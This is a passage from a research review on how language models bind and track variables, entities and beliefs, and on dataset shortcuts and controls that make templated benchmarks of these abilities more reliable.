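The chain-following mechanism generalized better than the shortcut. Accuracy stayed high on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not in the first lines. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell as chains grew longer and dropped sharply for programs much shorter or longer than those in training.

A probe for the values of all variables at once got only 9 percent of program states right. Wu and colleagues infer that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But the question comes last, so the model's activations on earlier lines cannot depend on which variable it asks about. The probe may also have done poorly because each line holds the value of its own variable and no single activation holds all the values.

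### Chains in pretrained models

General language models follow much shorter chains. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested 13 base models on programs with three chains. The longest chains the models followed with 80 percent accuracy had 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. More layers did not solve the problem, since OLMo-3-32B, with 64 layers, and OLMo-3-7B, with 32, both managed about 2.6 lines.

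A small edit made a large difference. Jin and colleagues left every weight of Qwen3-8B unchanged and trained a low-rank adjustment (a LoRA) to the activations entering one layer:

h_new = s h + BAh

Here A and B are narrow matrices and s is a single number. Together they contain 65,537 trained values, less than 0.01 percent of the model's size. On programs with two chains of 24 lines, accuracy rose from 15.5 to 99 percent.

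The edit changes each token separately, so only the original attention heads move information between lines. A probe for which chain a line belongs to showed that, without the edit, this information stopped at the fourth line. With the edit, it reached line 5 by the end of layer 16 and line 16 by the end of layer 22. When the researchers stopped each line from attending to the line that defines its variable in layers 14 to 22, accuracy fell to chance. Blocking this attention in later layers had almost no effect. The edit also had to come early enough, since moving it from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the longest reliable chain from 20.5 to 5.2 lines.

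Jin and colleagues argue that the edit draws on an ability the model already has instead of teaching it the task. They applied the same training to earlier versions of OLMo. The version pretrained on 84 billion tokens could then follow chains of 10 lines, and the version pretrained on 336 billion could follow chains of 24, so pretraining seems to supply much of what the edit uses. Distractors still caused errors in Qwen3-8B. Mixing the lines of the two chains lowered accuracy at 24 lines to 76.5 percent, and adding a third chain lowered it to 58 percent at only 16 lines.

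*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) found related patterns in Pythia-1.4B. In chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", attention heads attended from each item to the one before it throughout training. For code assignments, the pattern appeared later and was shallower.

### Boxes inside boxes

Nested containers have received less attention. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) gives an example where an apple is in box two and box two is in box one. Given a shortened layout of the scene, a model answered that the apple was below and to the right of box one. Given the full layout, it answered that the apple was inside box one but still added "below". This is a single case, and it does not show how the model represents the boxes. In Tang and colleagues' study of how models track state changes, boxes contain objects but not other boxes.

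A system that packs the whole scene into one vector would lose detail quickly. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) studies models that compress a whole input this way. In its analysis, each level with b parts divides the trace of a change at the bottom by b, so with three parts per level, a change four levels down leaves 1/81 of its original trace. Language models could instead treat the containers as a chain and look up the apple's box, then the box around it.

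Moving the inner box would test this. If box two moves from box one to box three, the apple inside it moves too, although no sentence mentions the apple again. A model that follows the chain should place the apple in box three, while one that had stored "apple in box one" as a separate fact would still place it in box one.

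## Shortcuts that inflate scores on templated binding tasks

Most binding experiments use templates, which are sentences with fixed wording and slots for names and values. Fixed wording often fixes the order of the items too, and then order alone can give the right answers. Take a text about two people with three attributes each:

- Ann lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru.
- Ann works as a nurse and Bob works as a cook.
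- Ann likes rice and Bob likes soup.

A program could find Bob's job by noting that "Bob" is the second name in the text and returning the second job. In general, it would match the nth name with the nth value of the requested type. It would score 100 percent on any dataset built from this template without ever using the fact that "Bob" and "cook" are in the same clause.

If the second sentence becomes "Bob works as a cook and Ann works as a nurse", the rule gets both jobs wrong. If a coin toss decides the order separately for each attribute, the first attribute still fits the rule, because the names first occur in its sentence. On the other two attributes, the rule scores 50 percent on average, the same as guessing, so its overall score is 67 percent. It gets all six facts right in one text out of four. With a single coin toss for the whole text, the rule would still score 100 percent, because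 if Bob comes first in every sentence, he is also the first name. If only one attribute in ten is out of order, the rule still scores 90 percent.

A model that labels items by order may not follow this rule. It will pass on the shuffled text if it gives each job the number of the person in the same clause, but fail if it numbers the names and the jobs independently. Propositional probes gave an intermediate result. Their exact-match score fell by more than half when the countries came in the reverse order of the names, whereas a readout based on order alone would have scored zero.

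### Copying and recency

Several other rules also give right answers without binding:

| Rule | When it works | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the only candidate | The text mentions one country | Add a second person with another country |
| Give the latest value | The question is always about the last person | Ask about each person equally often |
| Choose by type | Ann has one country and one job | Give her a birthplace as well as a home |
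| Go by a word's usual role | Ann always hires and Bob is always hired | Let each name fill both roles |

Steele and colleagues measured how much copying can add to a score. Their texts about second-order beliefs normally mention two colours, the one Ben believes is correct and the actual one. A model with three billion parameters scored 0.94 on a variant that mentioned only one colour. With both colours it scored 0.28, below the 0.50 expected from guessing between them, because it tended to name the actual colour. Testing only the one-colour variant would have made the model look competent at handling beliefs about beliefs.

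To detect recency, they randomized the order of events and compared accuracy between the two orders. In the stories about two painters, Pythia-2.8B was right half as often when the painter Carol saw acted first as when that painter acted last. The average score can hide such a gap. In stories where someone moves an object, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly chose a location by its position in the text, although its average score of about 0.6 suggests weak but real ability. Its accuracy differed by 0.6 to 0.7 between the two orders. With that average, a gap of 0.6 means accuracy of about 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other.

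Worked examples in the prompt can also teach a shortcut. On texts where a belief conflicts with reality, four examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.95. The same examples led the 3B model to answer based on order, and its accuracy on belief questions fell. Steele and colleagues wrote the examples with verbs and sentence patterns that differed from those in the test, so that a model could not succeed by copying from the same place in the sentence.

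### Small vocabularies and words with fixed roles

Li and Webb studied how training data affects whether a model learns abstract roles at all. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2 Small from scratch on patterns of arbitrary words. Each prompt contains a complete example and an incomplete one:

- In the pattern ABA, "cat dog cat, sun map" should continue with "sun".
- In the pattern ABB, "cat dog dog, sun map" should continue with "map".

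The model has to work out whether the third word repeats the one in role A or the one in role B. Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word over 1,000 prompts of each pattern, using the same words for both. They then exchanged the averages at every layer:

new activation = old activation − average(ABA) + average(ABB)

The words in the prompt stay the same. If the model uses an abstract label for the role, it should now answer "map" instead of "sun". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes in this way.

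The table shows the flip rate at the point in training when accuracy first reached 95 percent. Each model had two million training prompts, so the vocabulary size also determines how many of them begin with the same two words:

| Words in the vocabulary | Possible opening pairs | Training prompts per pair | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,450 | 816 | 0% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 202 | 5% |
| 500 | 249,500 | 8 | close to 100% |
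| 10,000 | about 100 million | 0.02 | close to 100% |

Li and Webb attribute the low flip rates to a solution based on statistics of individual words. Such a solution is possible with 100 words but not with 10,000, probably because with 10,000 the model almost never sees the same pair twice (third column). More varied patterns also raised the flip rate. With 100 words, it was 5 percent for two patterns and 95 percent for ten.

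The flip rate also rose with the number of training examples, from near zero with 200 to 100 percent with 100,000. But the models trained on few examples failed on new prompts too, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

An ordinary test does not reveal a bias in which roles words fill during training. In another experiment, some words filled only role A during training and others filled only role B. As the share of such words rose from zero to 100 percent, the flip rate fell from 98 percent to near zero, while accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum.

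Li and Webb exposed the difference with a reversed-role test, which puts role-A words in role B and vice versa. A model that has learned the pattern should be unaffected, but one that has learned which words go where will give wrong answers. Models trained on 100 words with full role bias failed this test. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed it at every level of bias, so fixed roles do the most harm when there are few words. The flip rates in the role-bias experiment also come from reversed prompts, so a rate near zero may partly mean that the model could not handle them.

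A model with a flip rate of zero can still learn abstract roles later in training. When Li and Webb kept training the models with 50 or 100 words long after those models had reached high accuracy, the flip rate rose sharply. With 50 words, this took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching 95 percent accuracy. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve, already had a flip rate of 96 percent when it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution and had to learn the general one directly.

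They repeated the experiments with entities and attributes, in sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". This time they swapped the averaged labels of the first and second pairs at the queried name. The flip rate was 23 percent with five words and at or near 100 percent with larger vocabularies. It fell from 100 to 44 percent when each word was used only as an entity or only as an attribute. Ordinary language is close to that condition, since "Alice" is rarely an attribute and "tall" is rarely an entity.

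A model cannot get the answer here from fixed roles, because knowing that "tall" is an attribute does not show whose attribute it is. The lower flip rate is therefore better evidence of less abstract labels than of a failure to bind. A high flip rate does not require attention, since a plain feedforward network reached 100 percent on the same task without role bias.

All these results concern training data. A test with only 16 countries does not change how a pretrained model learned to bind. But when researchers train a probe or fine-tune a model on a small templated dataset, the probe or fine-tuned model can learn word-specific rules even if the original model has a general one.

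### Precautions in entity tracking

Researchers met the same problem earlier, in work on whether models track changing objects. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues trained a probe on texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid, with instructions such as pouring one beaker into another. The probe identified the state of 75 to 76 percent of the beakers. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed this result and found that most cases were trivial. In 62.7 percent, the beaker was still in its initial state. In many others, it was empty, which could be inferred from just an instruction to drain it.

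| Cases | Share of the data | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Requiring the history of changes | 12.4% | 3.1% |

The probe's overall score came almost entirely from the trivial cases (0.876 × 86.8 + 0.124 × 3.1 = 76.4). Kim and Schuster point out that the low score on the other cases could result from a problem with the setup or with the model.

They then built the dataset of seven boxes that many later studies use, and took four precautions:

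1. The answers should not follow patterns that are common in ordinary text, where eggs often end up in a bowl.
2. No single word or phrase should give away the answer, so there is no instruction that empties a box.
3. Examples and test questions should share few words. One version replaces "Box 1" and "car" with "Container A" and "furby".
4. A model should not be able to reuse an example by changing the nouns. If an initial description in the training set has two objects in the first box and one in each of the others, none in the test set has the same arrangement.

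A demanding guessing baseline picks up to three objects from the clauses that mention the box in question. Of the models tested, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the initial contents, so they scored high on unchanged boxes and low on changed ones. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) also reported the two kinds of boxes separately, because a model can answer questions about unchanged boxes by copying.

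When Kim and Schuster trained the smaller model T5 on the task, it was almost perfect on new texts in the same format. Its accuracy dropped substantially when the test used different wording. When the training texts also had no more than two changes each, T5 did no better than the guessing baseline, so the nearly perfect score was little evidence of a general ability.

Even with these precautions, the dataset allows a shortcut. Each object occurs in only one box, so a model can treat "Remove the pill from Box 0" as an instruction to stop mentioning the pill. Tang and colleagues found evidence of this inside CodeLlama-13B. The activations at "pill" contain a label for removal, and erasing it makes the model name the pill again. Erasing similar information at the box number does not. The model seems to treat the object as removed from the whole text rather than from a particular box.

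They wrote three tests, of 300 texts each, in which this strategy gives wrong answers. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| Test | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and one is removed from Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is removed from Box 1 and then put in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

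The two pills are a fairer test than the hat because the instruction about the hat is contradictory. A text about people can pose the same test. If Ann and Bob both live in Laos and Ann moves away, a model that removes Laos from the whole text will also lose the information that Bob lives there.

Erasing the removal label at a single layer corrected 73 percent of the smaller model's errors with the pills and 74 percent of the larger model's. It corrected only 24 percent of the smaller model's errors with the peach, where the model also has to work out which instruction came last.

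### Stress tests of belief benchmarks

Belief tasks have a similar history. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) reversed a reported success by making small changes to the stories that preserved the principle of the task. Ullman argues that researchers should start from scepticism and give failures more weight than average scores. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) attributed fragile performance to shortcuts.

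A failure on an altered story does not prove that the model used a shortcut on the original. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) made step-by-step changes to an altered story about a transparent container. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees the container also recognizes what is inside. They may have lacked this piece of common sense rather than the concept of belief.

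Newer models pass most of these tests. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the published ones were in the training data. Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini did well on five of the seven kinds of alteration but failed almost completely on the other two. In one failure, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude labelled this a classic false belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although he would presumably see that the flower was gone when he came in. A familiar template can therefore also lead a model to the wrong answer.

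Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts systematically in eight belief benchmarks:

1. They showed a language model a small sample of questions and asked it to propose simple rules for answering them.
2. They turned each rule into a program and ran it on other questions from the same benchmark.
3. They flagged the benchmark if a program beat the baseline by at least 20 percentage points. The baseline was random guessing or always giving the commonest answer, whichever scored higher.
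4. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted the right answer.

Four of the eight benchmarks had shortcuts: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. In Hi-ToM, one rule answered 95 percent of all questions and 99 percent of those about third- and fourth-order beliefs. For a question about where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the rule gives the beans' location when Nathan left, regardless of Emma and Jack. Zhong and colleagues had become suspicious because their model, after training on Hi-ToM, scored over 95 percent on the higher-order questions but 89.5 percent on the supposedly easier ones.

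Training on such data may do harm. After training, a 3B model's score rose from 49.5 percent to more than 93 percent on ExploreToM but fell from 38.5 percent to between 31 and 33 percent on Hi-ToM. The gain did not carry over to Hi-ToM, but the drop is not a clean measure of lost reasoning ability because Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own.

A benchmark without an obvious shortcut may still measure something other than belief. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o convert stories into lists of actions, while an ordinary program worked out the resulting states. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o scored 61.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning alone, 77.4 percent with the list of actions and 88.3 percent with the states as well, compared with 82.5 percent for people. Yi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in reading the story and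 tracking changes. But their program also recorded who had seen each object and heard each remark, which is part of working out what someone believes.

### The case for templates

Using real text does not solve these problems. Kim and Schuster generated their data because they could not guarantee any of the four precautions with recipes or science texts. Templates also let researchers change one thing at a time, which interchange interventions require.

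Templated tasks can include matched pairs that rarely occur in natural text, as in the Python task used by Sahin and colleagues. In one program, b is a copy of a list. An item in the original list then changes from 5 to 7, so b still contains 5. In the matched program, b is a second name for the list, and the item changes from 7 to 5, so b also contains 5. The answer is 5 in both programs, but it is the old value in the first and the new value in the second. If copying an attention head's output from the model's run on one program to its run on the other changes the answer, the head cannot simply have carried over the word "5".

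Some mechanisms found with templates still work when the wording changes. Steele and colleagues used sentences with "believes" to train their router, the subspace that selects whether the model reports a belief or a fact. The router also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model they tried. However, they list their small set of templates as a limitation.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that formulaic tasks can even make models look worse than they are. They used templates to write short, readable stories in which characters move up to four objects between up to four places. They compared the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong locations, rather than asking for a box's contents. Pythia models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters,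 and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 89.6 percent. On a similar multiple-choice task with limited reading time, 43 people averaged 79.3 percent, after Drożdż and Heilbron excluded participants who scored below 50 percent.

Performance held up when the objects had invented names or were in unlikely places, so the models were not relying on familiar combinations of words. Drożdż and Heilbron also varied which object they asked about, to separate the effect of recency from that of the story's complexity. But each object has only one location at a time, so while the results are good evidence that models can update a single attribute, they do not test whether models can keep several attributes apart.

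### Controls for a test with several attributes

Suppose a test gives each person a birthplace and a home. A strict version could state that Ann was born in Laos and lives in Peru, while Bob was born in Peru and lives in Laos. Both attributes are countries, so type does not separate them, and each country belongs to both people. The test would also need these controls:

- Shuffle the order of the people separately for each attribute, and the order of the attributes separately for each person. Otherwise, a position in the text still identifies a fact.
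- Ask about every fact equally often, and report accuracy for each order as well as the average.
- Vary the wording so that the country sometimes comes before the name, as in "Laos is where Ann was born". This exposes a model that picks the nearest name.
- Let every word fill every role it sensibly can. In relations between people, Ann should hire Bob in some texts and Bob should hire Ann in others.
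- If training a probe or a model, hold out words, combinations and sentence patterns, and add a reversed-role test.
- Include a version with one person and one country. A model that fails on it has a problem with the wording or the format, not with binding.

Researchers should also run simple rules on the finished test and publish the rules' scores. The baseline should be the best rule's score, which may be higher than that of random guessing. In the crossed sentences, for example, storing half the facts is enough to score 75 percent.

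With a crossed text, two different mistakes can produce the same wrong answer. If a model answers that Ann lives in Laos, which is both her birthplace and Bob's home, it may have confused her home with her birthplace or confused her with Bob. A second version with four different countries would show which mistake it made. That version is easier because no country recurs, so it cannot replace the crossed text. The same is true of CausalToM, which uses distinct objects.
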